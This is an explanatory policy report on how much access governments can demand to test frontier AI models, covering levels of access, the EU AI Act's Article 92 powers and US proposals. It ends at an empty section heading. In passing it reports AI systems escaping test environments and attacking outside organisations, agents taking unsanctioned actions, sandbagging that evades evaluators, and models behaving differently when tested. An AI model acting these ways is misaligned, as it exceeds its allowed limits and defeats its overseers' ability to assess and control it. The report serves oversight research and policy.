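# How much access governments can demand to test an AI model, from API queries to a copy of the weights

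## What testers can be given: levels of access to an AI model

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day, usually a large language model like those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Before or after its release, people outside the company that built it may test whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and whether its protections hold. Some of these testers work for private firms and non-profits, and others work for governments, notably at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). What they can find out depends heavily on access, meaning what the developer lets them see, do and keep. Access ranges from an interface for sending questions to a complete copy of the model.

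### From a question to an answer

A language model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. Training starts with random numbers and adjusts them repeatedly until the model predicts text well. Later rounds teach it to follow instructions and to refuse dangerous ones. The weights hold everything the model learned, including the refusals. Anyone who has the file and enough hardware can run the model without asking the developer, and can also change it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) cites several experiments in which fine-tuning, a short round of further training, on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training.

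Customers of a closed model cannot access its weights. They send text through an application programming interface (API), a connection between programs, to the developer's machines, which run the model. Details differ between companies, but the process is roughly as follows. The developer adds its own standing instructions, called the system prompt. An input filter, often a smaller model called a classifier, scores the text for danger and may block it. Software then splits the text into tokens (words or parts of words) and turns each into a list of numbers. The model's layers combine these numbers with the weights, producing intermediate results called activations. The last layer produces logits, one score for every token that could come next. A standard formula turns a score z into a probability by dividing e^z by the sum of e^z over all the candidates. With only two candidates, scoring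 2 and 0, the first gets about 88% and the second 12%. A sampling rule picks one token, the software adds it to the text, and the process repeats for the next token.

Many models write out reasoning, called the chain of thought, before answering. The developer may show this reasoning in full, in summary or not at all. An output filter then checks the answer and may block it, and monitoring software may flag the user's account.

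Someone testing the ordinary product sees only the prompt and the final response. Suppose a tester asks how to culture a dangerous bacterium and gets a refusal. The input filter may have caught the question, the model may have declined it, or the output filter may have withheld a good answer. These can look the same to the tester, and as Casper and colleagues point out, a tester with queries alone cannot study the filters separately from the rest of the system. Further access reveals some of the steps between prompt and response. Filter scores show what the filters caught, and the raw chain of thought can show whether the model was refusing or was unable to answer. Token probabilities show the answers the model nearly gave. Activations show the model's intermediate computations. Gradients, which developers compute in training but don't need when serving customers, show how a result would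 change if an activation or a weight changed slightly.

The filters are part of the system, the product built around the model, not the model itself. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) make this distinction in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a report for the British defence think tank RUSI, and note that one model can be used in many systems with different risks. A copy of the weights doesn't include the filters, so a government agency that wants to test the protections customers encounter needs access to the running system, even if it also has the weights.

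### Five levels

| Level | What the tester can do | What the developer exposes | Where the weights sit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box (query) access | Send inputs and read outputs, sometimes with the written reasoning | The model's behaviour, including dangerous answers if the filters are off | Developer's systems |
| Grey-box access | The same, plus some internals, such as token probabilities or selected activations | Clues to the model's size and design | Developer's systems |
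| Fine-tuning access | Train the model further on the tester's own data, usually through the developer's interface | A way to remove refusals, and knowledge of what removes them | Developer's systems |
| White-box access | Read and alter all internals and run any computation on the model | Nearly everything about how the model works, perhaps enough to rebuild parts of it | Developer's systems |
| Weight transfer | All of that, on the tester's own machines and out of the developer's sight | The model itself, which the developer cannot reliably recall | Government's or contractor's systems |

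Most outside testing happens in the top row. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes black-box access as typical of current third-party evaluations.

The rows don't specify which version of the model the tester gets. A developer can offer query access to the public product, to the same model with its filters off, or to a version without refusal training, and the meaning of the results depends on which one is tested. In July 2026 AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with the developers' cyber filters disabled, to measure the most the models could do. Agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) cautioned that results from such a set-up are limited evidence about ordinary customer use. Still, a tester in the top row can learn a good deal about danger if given the right version.

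### What testers may do, and who holds the copy

White-box access lets a tester read every activation, compute gradients and retrain the model, but it doesn't require giving the tester a copy of the weights. The tester can instead send instructions through a purpose-built interface or work on the developer's premises. People arguing about white-box access often don't separate what a tester can do with the model from who holds the weights. Ordinary customers have long had a limited form of this access. OpenAI, for example, let them fine-tune GPT-3.5 through an API without giving them the weights.

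Under what Casper and colleagues call "de facto white-box access", testers can indirectly run any process they like on a model but cannot copy its parameters (weights). This access permits all ten of the techniques in their comparison that work on the model itself, from simple test sets to gradient-based attacks and fine-tuning. That is probably the most useful fact in the access literature for anyone drafting a demand, because it means that needing to look inside a model doesn't by itself justify taking a copy.

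It is a classification, though, not an experiment. It assumes an interface that can carry any computation a tester might want, and Casper and colleagues say that designing one that is comprehensive, flexible and secure all at once is an open research problem. Two years later, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reported that outside evaluators had not yet piloted white-box access on a closed model.

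A tester who can run enough computations on a model may be able to reconstruct its weights without being given a copy. If the tester knows an activation *a* and the product *wa*, dividing one by the other gives the weight *w*. Casper and colleagues therefore warn that releasing such products may allow reconstruction, though they think releasing a small subset of the weights themselves is unlikely to pose much risk. Even token probabilities can reveal the width of a model's internal layers. Protecting the weights therefore requires some limit on which results leave the building, as well as a ban on removing copies.

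Having a copy of the weights doesn't guarantee that an agency can use them well. Fine-tuning needs code and settings that developers often spend weeks or months getting right, according to Casper and colleagues. An agency with the weights but no documentation could easily run worse fine-tuning tests than one using the developer's own tools.

### Access, information and time

Charnock and colleagues divide external access into access to the model, information about the model (such as documentation), and time.

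A developer can give testers four kinds of information: training data, how it deploys the model, its own test results, and its safety measures. Disclosure of each can be minimal, substantial or comprehensive. For internal test results, minimal disclosure may be no more than a yes-or-no assurance. OpenAI once gave the evaluation group METR an assurance of this kind, saying that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own. Substantial disclosure adds the methods, sample sizes and confidence intervals, and comprehensive disclosure means full reports with transcripts of attempted attacks. Each step helps a tester see where the developer's testing was thin, but also gives the tester more information that a competitor or an attacker would want.

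Time is the easiest of the three to overlook. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show how they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Charnock and colleagues argue that in one to three weeks, testers can run existing benchmarks and basic attacks but usually cannot build new tests or repeat failed ones. Longer periods cause delay, and the developer may keep changing the model in the meantime, so the version tested may differ from the one released to the public.

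More access can make up for a small shortage of time. Token probabilities, for example, give more reliable statistics from fewer samples, which helps a tester who is short of time. Larger shortages of time or access are harder to make up for. A backdoor (hidden behaviour that a secret trigger sets off) is very hard to find by queries alone, even for a tester who has the whole training dataset, and deep access is of little use to a team that has no time to use it.

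Charnock and colleagues then bundle the three into access levels:

- **AL1** combines query access with limited information and at least 20 business days. The access is better than a customer's: it takes in the raw chain of thought, versions from different points in training, versions without refusal training, and the ability to switch filters off.
- **AL2** adds fine-tuning on the tester's own data, control over sampling, token probabilities and the filters' responses, along with a detailed account of the developer's testing methods.
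- **AL3** adds full access to activations, gradients and filters, training with an objective of the tester's own design, full internal reports, and more than 20 business days.

They match these to three standards in the Code: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes. This is their own interpretation, and they concede that the Code allows others. They worked from public information, so actual practice may differ from what they describe.

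Their classes do not match the table's five rows exactly. Charnock and colleagues count fine-tuning on custom data as grey-box and fine-tuning with a custom objective as white-box, whereas Casper and colleagues exclude all fine-tuning from ordinary grey-box access. The table avoids this dispute by giving fine-tuning its own row, which fits the facts reasonably well because a tester with a fine-tuning interface can change a model deeply without seeing its internals. AL3 also does not separate white-box access from weight transfer. It specifies what testers may do, and Charnock and colleagues expect developers to reduce the risk by keeping the weights on their own servers or by hosting testers on site. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) does make this distinction, listing de facto white-box access, which corresponds to the table's white-box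 row, as a separate level below full access.

Hurel and colleagues use the same labels as Charnock and colleagues, AL1 to AL3, but define them differently. They place the raw chain of thought and the system prompt at AL2 rather than AL1. Their AL2 also includes some activations, which Charnock and colleagues leave out of theirs. Their AL3 includes "full access to model weights" but doesn't specify whether a copy may leave the developer. A demand that lists the operations, the documents and the number of days would therefore leave less room for dispute than a demand for "AL2 access".

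### Testing by agreement and testing under a demand

Both sets of levels grew out of voluntary testing. Charnock and colleagues offer theirs as a menu from which companies choose according to their own priorities, but a company facing a legally binding demand does not have that choice. Hurel and colleagues explicitly exclude access by regulators and law enforcement.

AISI tests models by agreement with developers. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) states that the institute has no legal power to make a company share a model, and that giving it one would take legislation. Companies have still voluntarily given quite deep access. Charnock and colleagues record that OpenAI and Anthropic gave AISI and CAISI several versions of their safety classifiers, together with design details, known weaknesses and classifier scores. CAISI, which also tests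 by agreement, now has arrangements with five developers, and labs supply it with model versions with reduced guardrails, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* (2026).

Developers can withhold access that they grant voluntarily. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that in April 2026 AISI was the only government body outside the US to receive Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing. On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving AISI early access, though similar US organisations had it. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* found no confirmed explanation. Later that month the White House asked the leading labs to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews, and AISI regained access after 17 days. AISI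 had no legal remedy in either case.

Some statutes let an agency demand access to a model, such as the EU law under which the European Commission can evaluate general-purpose models. The developer must comply or face a penalty. The agency can demand only what the statute covers, and it may have to give reasons, which a court may review. Under a voluntary agreement, a developer may well provide access that no agency could have compelled.

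### The order of work

Anyone drafting a demand for access does best to start with the question the test must answer. "Is this model dangerous?" is too broad to settle what access a tester needs. "Can it break into a company network when nothing makes it refuse?" is much better. "Do the filters stop a customer who tries?" is a different question, and answering it requires the finished system with every protection running. The next step is to identify which law allows the demand, which agency holds that power, and which models and purposes it covers. The last step is to choose the lowest level of access that can answer the question and explain why the level below would fail. An agency that starts by deciding it wants the weights will end up looking for a question to justify that choice.

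Where the test runs is a separate decision. Options include the developer's API, a room on the developer's premises, a secure enclave (protected hardware designed to keep even the machine's operator from reading its contents) and the government's own computers. The last step is to set the terms, which should specify the exact version of the model, the operations testers may perform, the documents they receive, the number of working days, what may leave the test environment, and the date access ends.

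## The EU's power to demand access to a general-purpose AI model

Article 92 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, empowers the European Commission, the EU's executive, to demand access to a general-purpose AI model to test it. The Commission can fine a provider (the company that develops the model and puts it on the market) for refusing. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies, has held the power since 2 August 2026. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which entered into force on 10 August, lists the kinds of access the Commission may demand, including access to model weights.

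The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently do many different tasks, according to *Article 92*, the Future of Life Institute's annotated copy of the provision. Some of these models also pose what the Act calls systemic risk, meaning their high-impact capabilities could cause widespread harm, for instance to public health or security. Providers of these riskier models have extra duties, such as evaluating the models, reducing the risks and reporting serious incidents. Providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026).

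### From an information request to an access decision

The AI Office normally starts by asking for documents. Under Article 91 it can require technical documentation, summaries of training data and the provider's own reports on its model. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) treats this power as the foundation of the whole system, since the Office cannot tell whether a provider is meeting its duties without reliable information.

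The Commission sent its first requests within about five weeks of gaining the power. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), they went to selected developers of the most advanced models and covered protection against theft by people or other AI systems, the access developers give outside evaluators, and what developers do with the evaluators' recommendations. A provider that has told the AI Office it let an outside firm fine-tune its model would struggle to argue later that the Commission cannot safely do the same.

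Before demanding access, the AI Office may choose to hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about its internal testing and safeguards. This is probably the provider's best chance to propose a narrower form of access, because the Commission has not yet set the terms of access.

The European Commission's *Article 92*, a page with the text as amended to July 2026, sets out two grounds for an evaluation:

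- **Compliance.** The AI Office may check whether a provider is meeting its obligations, but only where the information it gathered under Article 91 is insufficient.
- **Systemic risk.** The AI Office may investigate systemic risks at EU level, but only for models that the Act classes as having systemic risk.

On the compliance ground, the Commission must already have gathered information and be able to explain why it was insufficient, so a provider that fully answers the Commission's requests has some protection against an evaluation. The systemic-risk ground has no such condition, so on the wording alone, the AI Office could evaluate a frontier model without first requesting information.

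The Act names one expected trigger for a systemic-risk evaluation, a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, which is a reasoned warning that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The AI Office can act without an alert, since Article 92 mentions it only with the words "in particular". The panel has 60 independent experts, and the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* records a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about incidents in which developers lost control of models. On either ground for an evaluation, the AI Office must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, but doesn't need its consent.

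The request for access must state its legal basis, its purpose and reasons, the deadline, and the fines for failing to comply. The implementing regulation also requires the Commission's decision to specify the technical means, tools, components and conditions of access. The decision may set minimum technical requirements, such as how quickly the model must respond and how many requests it must handle. A demand for "full access" without the required details would therefore be defective.

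Fines under Article 101 can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that blocking a model evaluation "is finable on its own", even if the provider has done nothing else wrong. The Commission has five years to impose a fine, and each request for access restarts that period, up to a total of ten years in most cases. If an evaluation reveals a serious problem, Article 93 lets the Commission require the provider to fix it, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

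A provider has few ways to resist an access decision before the deadline. It can ask for more time before then, giving reasons. It can also challenge the decision in the EU courts, but bringing a case doesn't by itself suspend the decision. PPC Land reports that AI & Partners, a Dutch business association, objected that providers have no way to contest access terms before having to comply. Article 94 of the Act may partly address this, because it gives model providers the procedural rights that companies have under EU product-safety enforcement, including a right to reasons and normally to a hearing beforehand. The implementing regulation's own provisions on written replies apply only once the Commission has sent preliminary findings and is considering a fine.

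### What the Commission can demand

Article 2(2) of the implementing regulation opens with a general limit, that access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation". It then names six kinds of access that a decision may include:

- access through an API
- internal access, which the regulation doesn't define
- source code
- model weights
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while someone is interacting with the model.

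The listed forms of access range from ordinary queries to at least white-box access. Changing the system's state would, on a natural reading, include overwriting activations while the model runs. The list is open-ended, and access may extend to every level the provider gives its own employees, or beyond.

AI & Partners called the employee comparison "an inconsistent, provider-dependent standard", and the criticism has some merit. A company with lax internal controls would expose more than one that lets only a handful of engineers access the weights. But the comparison also helps the Commission answer a provider that calls some form of access technically impossible when its own staff use it every day. A provider also can't avoid a demand for access by tightening its staff's permissions, because the Commission isn't limited to the access employees have.

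A careful drafter would assume that access must be "necessary", even though "appropriate" is a looser word that can cover access where something less intrusive would have worked as well. Article 2(4) refers to the elements of the model that are "necessary" for the evaluation, the regulation's preamble mentions proportionality, and the Commission's decisions must satisfy EU law's general proportionality test anyway.

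The provider must also make sure that the access it gives is free of technical or other constraints that "materially impede an appropriate evaluation". The regulation gives no examples, but a cap of a few hundred queries a day could ruin a test that needs thousands, and monitoring software might suspend the testers' account as soon as they ask about pathogens. Input and output filters would be a constraint in a test of what the model can do, but not in a test of the filters themselves. The regulation leaves open whether a provider must also build a version of the model that doesn't yet exist.

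The word "materially" allows for security measures. Requiring testers to work in a locked room, or on machines that block downloads, isn't unlawful just because it is inconvenient. It becomes a problem when it prevents testers from doing the work that the decision describes.

### Switching off the provider's logs

Under Article 2(3), the Commission may require a provider to disable logging that could record the Commission's access, to the extent necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. Uuk (2026) supported this power in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, a submission for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. Uuk argued that a provider that can watch the tests could adapt the model's behaviour to them.

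BSA (2026), a software industry association whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, wanted the power removed. It found no basis for the power in Article 92 and argued that without logs a provider cannot verify that testers used their access only for the stated purpose. It proposed that both sides agree on a logging protocol.

Both concerns are reasonable, and they mostly involve different records. The provider could learn the test questions from the content of prompts and outputs. To protect its weights, it needs other records, such as who connected, when, and how much data left the system. A decision could disable logging of prompts and outputs but keep these other records, and the words "to the extent necessary" seem to support this approach. If a decision disabled all logging, the provider would be unable to notice a theft of its weights, including a theft by someone who had broken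 into the testers' accounts.

### Who does the testing

The Commission can run an evaluation itself or appoint independent experts. Its own capacity is modest. The Commission's AI Office has 140 staff, of whom 40 work on AI safety (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*), and those 40 have other duties besides testing.

When judging whether an expert is independent, the Commission must "take into account" shared ownership, management, staff or resources, and contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. These ties do not automatically disqualify an expert. Experts must declare their interests, remain independent throughout the appointment and follow suitable security protocols, which the Commission must assess before appointing them. The Commission can choose experts through an open call, from a standing list or by public procurement,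 or appoint members of the scientific panel directly.

Uuk wanted rules closer to those of the European Medicines Agency, which bars experts who have worked for the pharmaceutical industry in the preceding three years. But Uuk conceded that strict rules could shrink the already small pool of people who can evaluate a frontier model. The proposal would therefore have let evaluators come straight from AI companies until August 2028, with tighter limits on past ties after that. It would also have barred evaluators from joining a provider for 12 months after an evaluation. The final text has neither the transition period nor the 12-month bar.

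A provider can object to an expert, giving reasons, and the Commission may end the appointment if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert fails the criteria. The regulation doesn't provide for the evaluation to pause while the objection is pending.

### Interim measures

Article 5(3) lets the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. The matter must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act covers, and the Commission must have a prima facie finding (one that looks sound at first sight) that the provider has broken the Act.

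A provider's refusal to give access would probably not be enough for the Commission to use this power. The Commission would also have to show urgency and a risk of serious damage, and it might have little evidence of either without access. The power is more useful when evidence comes from another source, such as an incident report or a whistleblower, and the provider then delays the evaluation that would confirm it.

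### What changed between the draft and the final text

The Commission published a draft in March 2026 and took comments until 9 April. The main disputes came out as follows.

| Point | March draft | Final text | What respondents wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | On the list | On the list | BSA: delete; Uuk: keep |
| System state | "Inspect and modify" | "Inspect and modify" | BSA: inspect only |
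| Employee-level access | On the list | Still there, and not a ceiling | BSA: delete; AI & Partners: only "necessary and proportionate" access |
| Logging | "Disable and remove" | "Disable" | BSA: delete; Uuk: keep |
| Structured dialogue | Optional under the Act | Still optional | BSA: make it compulsory |
| Experts' interests | No duty to declare them, according to Uuk | Duty to declare them | Uuk: public declarations covering three years |
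| Reply to preliminary findings | At least 14 days | At least 21 days | BSA: add a right to an oral hearing |
| Interim measures | Only before proceedings open | Only before proceedings open | Uuk: at any stage |
| Length of an evaluation | No rule | No rule | Uuk: match it to the model's complexity and risk |
| Versions without safeguards | No mention | No mention | Uuk: include them expressly |

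BSA had also complained that the draft did not tie the scope of access to the purpose of the evaluation. The requirement that access be "appropriate" to the objectives partly meets that complaint. Industry's other gains were procedural, and every kind of access that BSA wanted deleted remains in the text.

Providers often run their models on cloud computers that belong to someone else, and may have no legal right to give the Commission access to them. BSA asked for access to be limited to infrastructure that the provider owns or controls, with a separate procedure for hosting companies, but the final text includes neither. A decision that demands access to hosting infrastructure should therefore identify who owns it.

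### Does "access to model weights" include a copy?

The regulation doesn't define the phrase. It could mean white-box access with the weights staying where they are, or it could mean that the provider must hand over a copy of the weights. The text gives some support to both readings, which have very different security consequences.

The list supports the reading that access to weights means receiving a copy. Weights have their own entry, separate from internal access, hosting infrastructure and the system's state. If those other entries already let testers do everything they wanted on the provider's machines, the entry for weights would add little unless it meant having the file.

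The rules on experts also suggest that testers will hold some material, although it might be no more than documents and test results. Experts must keep sensitive information secure and available to the Commission. The regulation also applies to them Article 78(2) of the Act, which requires authorities to protect the data they obtain and delete it once they no longer need it.

During drafting, BSA told the Commission that access to weights would conflict with developers' duty to keep them in custody, and recommended alternatives that "preserve developer custody". The Commission kept the phrase in its draft and added nothing to rule out demands for a copy of the weights.

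The regulation's wording suggests that "access" does not include receiving a copy of the model, because it uses other words for handing things over. Providers "submit" documents and source code in reply to preliminary findings, and Article 14 governs "transmission" to the Commission. Article 14 covers electronic signatures, viruses and registered mail, but not how to move, store or destroy model weights, which foreign intelligence services would like to steal. If the Commission had meant to take copies of frontier models, it would probably have included rules for handling them.

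Other provisions suggest that the model stays on the provider's machines. The Commission would have no reason to set response times or have the provider's logs disabled if it ran the model on its own computers. This evidence is not conclusive, because API access requires the same provisions.

The Swedish version, which the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* reproduces and which is as official as the English, offers a small clue to what "access" means. The English text uses "access" for both access to a model and a company's access to the Commission's case file, where the company receives documents. The Swedish text uses *åtkomst*, the usual computing term, for the model and *tillgång* for the file. This difference deserves only a little weight, because the Swedish text also uses *åtkomst* once for an expert's access to security protocols.

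The Act may be the biggest obstacle to demanding a copy of the weights. Article 92(3) allows access through APIs or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", and an implementing regulation can set out the details of that power but cannot expand it. Article 78(2) also allows authorities to request only data that is strictly necessary. It is hard to argue that a copy is strictly necessary if testers could do the same work on the provider's premises.

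The better reading is that the phrase covers full white-box access and, by itself, neither entitles the Commission to a copy of the weights nor rules one out. To demand a copy, the Commission would have to ask for one expressly in its decision and explain why testing on the provider's systems would materially impede the evaluation. No court has ruled on this question.

Much of BSA's case against weight access depends on whether the EU would receive a copy of the weights or inspect them on the developer's own machines. BSA warned of theft, citing a list by the research organisation RAND of 38 ways to attack model weights, and of setting a precedent for governments with weaker security or less respect for law. These objections are strong against handing over a copy but much weaker against inspection.

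Uuk's main example in favour of weight access has a similar gap. METR reported that its tests of OpenAI's o3 model were "not robust to sandbagging", meaning the model could have underperformed without METR noticing. Uuk concluded that METR would have needed access to the model's internal reasoning to catch this. That supports deeper access than queries and answers, but not possession of the weights.

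### The Code of Practice and an access decision

BSA also argued that the regulation should go no further than the EU's voluntary Code of Practice. According to BSA, Measure 3.5 of the Code doesn't require signatories to give evaluators the weights. Signatories can instead offer an API, testing on their premises or secure hardware. The Code requires appropriate access but doesn't specify a level.

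The Code is a poor guide to the limits of Article 92, though. It covers evaluations that a provider arranges with outsiders, and the provider makes the first judgement about what access is appropriate. The Commission uses Article 92 to check the provider, perhaps because it doubts what those evaluations found. The power would add little if the Commission could never see more than the provider had chosen to show its own evaluators.

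Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the Code, while Meta declined and may show compliance in some other way. Christoph notes that the Commission has promised signatories more trust and told non-signatories to expect more information requests. Article 92 applies to both groups.

The Code's norm of at least 20 business days doesn't bind the Commission either. The Commission may need less time for a narrow question and more for a model that behaves differently when it detects a test. The implementing regulation sets no minimum or maximum. A decision must set a deadline for the provider to grant access, but that deadline doesn't necessarily determine how long access lasts. A drafter who wants six weeks of testing should state that as a separate condition.

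### The Commission's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The first serious test of these powers began with two incidents in the summer of 2026. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic said that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the Commission. Citing the news outlet Euronews, Constantin (2026) wrote in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information.

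In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which might open that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). So as of 6 December, it had issued no Article 92 access decision to either company. It doesn't appear to have issued one to any other provider, since reporting on the first four months of enforcement describes only requests for information.

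Some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover the incidents because they happened during testing. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Article 2(8) also exempts research, testing and development before release, but not testing in real-world conditions. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

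Much may depend on whether each model was already on the market when it escaped. If it was, the exclusion in the definition no longer applies, and the provider already had a duty to assess and reduce the model's systemic risks. If the model had never been released, the lawyers have the stronger argument from the Act's text. The Commission might reply that attacking real companies over the internet is not laboratory research, but the Act's exception for real-world testing seems to be meant for planned trials, not accidents.

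The outcome matters for access as much as for fines, because Article 92 applies only to general-purpose models as the Act defines them. If a model that a company uses only for its own research falls outside the definition, the Commission can't demand access to it, however dangerous it may be. The Commission would then need the company's agreement, much as AISI does in Britain.

The EU has obtained access to models by agreement before. Anthropic agreed in June 2026 to give the EU access to its Mythos model after the EU had sought it for months, The Next Web reported. OpenAI had offered the Commission access to a new model without a legal demand, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. During the talks with Anthropic, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the Commission would make sure to receive access to Mythos "if needed" once its enforcement powers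 began in August.

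## Access provisions in US executive orders and bills, 2023 to 2026

As of 6 December 2026, no US federal statute clearly lets an agency compel a developer to open a model for testing, the way Article 92 of the EU AI Act does. Federal testers get access by agreement with developers. State laws require developers to publish and report information, and every federal proposal for compulsory access is still a bill or a draft.

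The proposals also differ on who would get access. A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would send materials, including weights, to the Energy Department. The FRONTIER Act of July 2026 would instead give access to a private assessor hired by the developer. Several of the measures below apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, a common legal threshold for frontier models.

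| Instrument | Who gets access, and from whom | What they get, and at which level | Penalty | Status on 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Commerce Department, from developers of models above 10^26 operations | Reports and the developer's own test results; no model access | Up to $10,000 or a year in prison for wilful refusal, under the Defense Production Act | Not in force; Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025 |
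| California SB 1047 (2024) | Private auditor and state attorney general, from developers of the costliest models | Unredacted documents; no model access spelled out | Up to 10% of the cost of training computation, 30% for repeats, where a violation caused or threatened serious harm | Never law; Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
| California SB 53 (2025) | State officials and the public, from frontier developers | Safety plans, incident reports and risk summaries; no model access | Up to $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
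| New York RAISE Act (2025) | State officials and the public, from large frontier developers | Safety plans and incident reports; no model access | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | Enacted; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| CAISI agreements (2024 and 2026) | CAISI, from five developers that agreed | Models before and after release, some with reduced guardrails | None | Operating |
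| Executive Order 14409 (2026) | Federal agencies, from developers that volunteer | Early access for up to 30 days; level unspecified | None | In force |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill, S. 2938 (2025) | Energy Department, from developers of systems above 10^26 operations | Code, training data and weights on request, so up to weight transfer | At least $1 million a day, and a ban on deployment | Bill |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 (July 2026) | Licensed private assessor, from the very largest developers | Records, staff and systems; arguably up to white-box access | Up to $1 million per violation per day | Bill; a revised version followed |
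| MONITOR Act (2026) | Independent verification organisations, from developers seeking a licence | Evaluation before release | No release without approval | Bill |
| SAFE AI Act (2026) | Government evaluators inside AI companies | Testing before internal or external deployment | Commerce could block release | Discussion draft |

### Reports under the Defense Production Act

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. The order told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing, or planning to develop, powerful models with both civilian and military uses. Companies had to describe their training plans, who held the weights and how the weights were protected. They also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately try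 to make a model misbehave.

The order required developers to report the results of their tests, so a company that tested little had little to report. No government tester gained access to a model under it. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026), a legal analysis for Lawfare, describes the order as requiring model testing, which is not strictly accurate. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly, but never finalized it. President Trump rescinded the order on his first day back in office (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

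A later president could still try to use the Defense Production Act to demand a model, but Ball and Frazier doubt that this would work. Title I of the Act lets the president make companies accept and prioritise defence contracts. Title III pays for the production of critical goods. Title VII allows the government to gather information, including by inspecting a firm's "books, records and properties", but the government usually does this to find weak points in supply chains. Ball and Frazier conclude that compelled disclosure of a model does not fit comfortably under any of these titles. They also dismiss the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and the Communications Act of 1934, because using either one would require interpretations that courts would probably reject.

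WSGR Data Advisor, a publication of the law firm Wilson Sonsini, puts more weight on the president's remaining authority to demand information about commercial capabilities that bear on national security. The two views are compatible. A demand for test reports has a precedent, but a demand to run the model would depend on arguing that a model is "property" and that running it is a form of inspection. That argument isn't absurd, but an agency that relied on it should expect a court challenge before running any tests.

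Agencies might get access to a particular model in other ways. They can use a search warrant or subpoena to obtain evidence for an investigation, or write testing rights into the contract when they buy a model. But neither a warrant nor a contract gives them a general power to test, because they can get a warrant only when they suspect a crime, and a seller can refuse the contract.

### California and New York

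California's legislature came closer than Congress to requiring outside scrutiny when it passed SB 1047 in 2024. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to hire an auditor every year from 2026 and to give the auditor any unredacted materials the audit required. The state attorney general could have requested the unredacted audit report. The auditor would have checked compliance with the bill's requirements, but the text did not specify a right to query the model or see its internals. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it singled out the largest models whether or not they were used in risky settings.

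SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, doesn't require audits. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework (a plan for handling catastrophic risks). They must also report serious incidents to the state and send state officials summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. They have to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, but the state can't order them to give anyone access to a model for testing.

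SB 53 could still affect access indirectly. A developer that violates its own published framework breaks the law, so if the framework promised outside testers fine-tuning access, for instance, the attorney general could enforce that promise. The risk of enforcement also gives a cautious developer a reason to promise less.

New York's RAISE Act likewise relies on published safety plans and incident reports. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it to resemble California's law more closely.

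The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have overridden both statutes on transparency, auditing and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office lists them, along with a similar Illinois law, SB 315, as laws the bill would override. Congress did not pass the bill, so the state laws stand.

### Testing by agreement, and the pressure to agree

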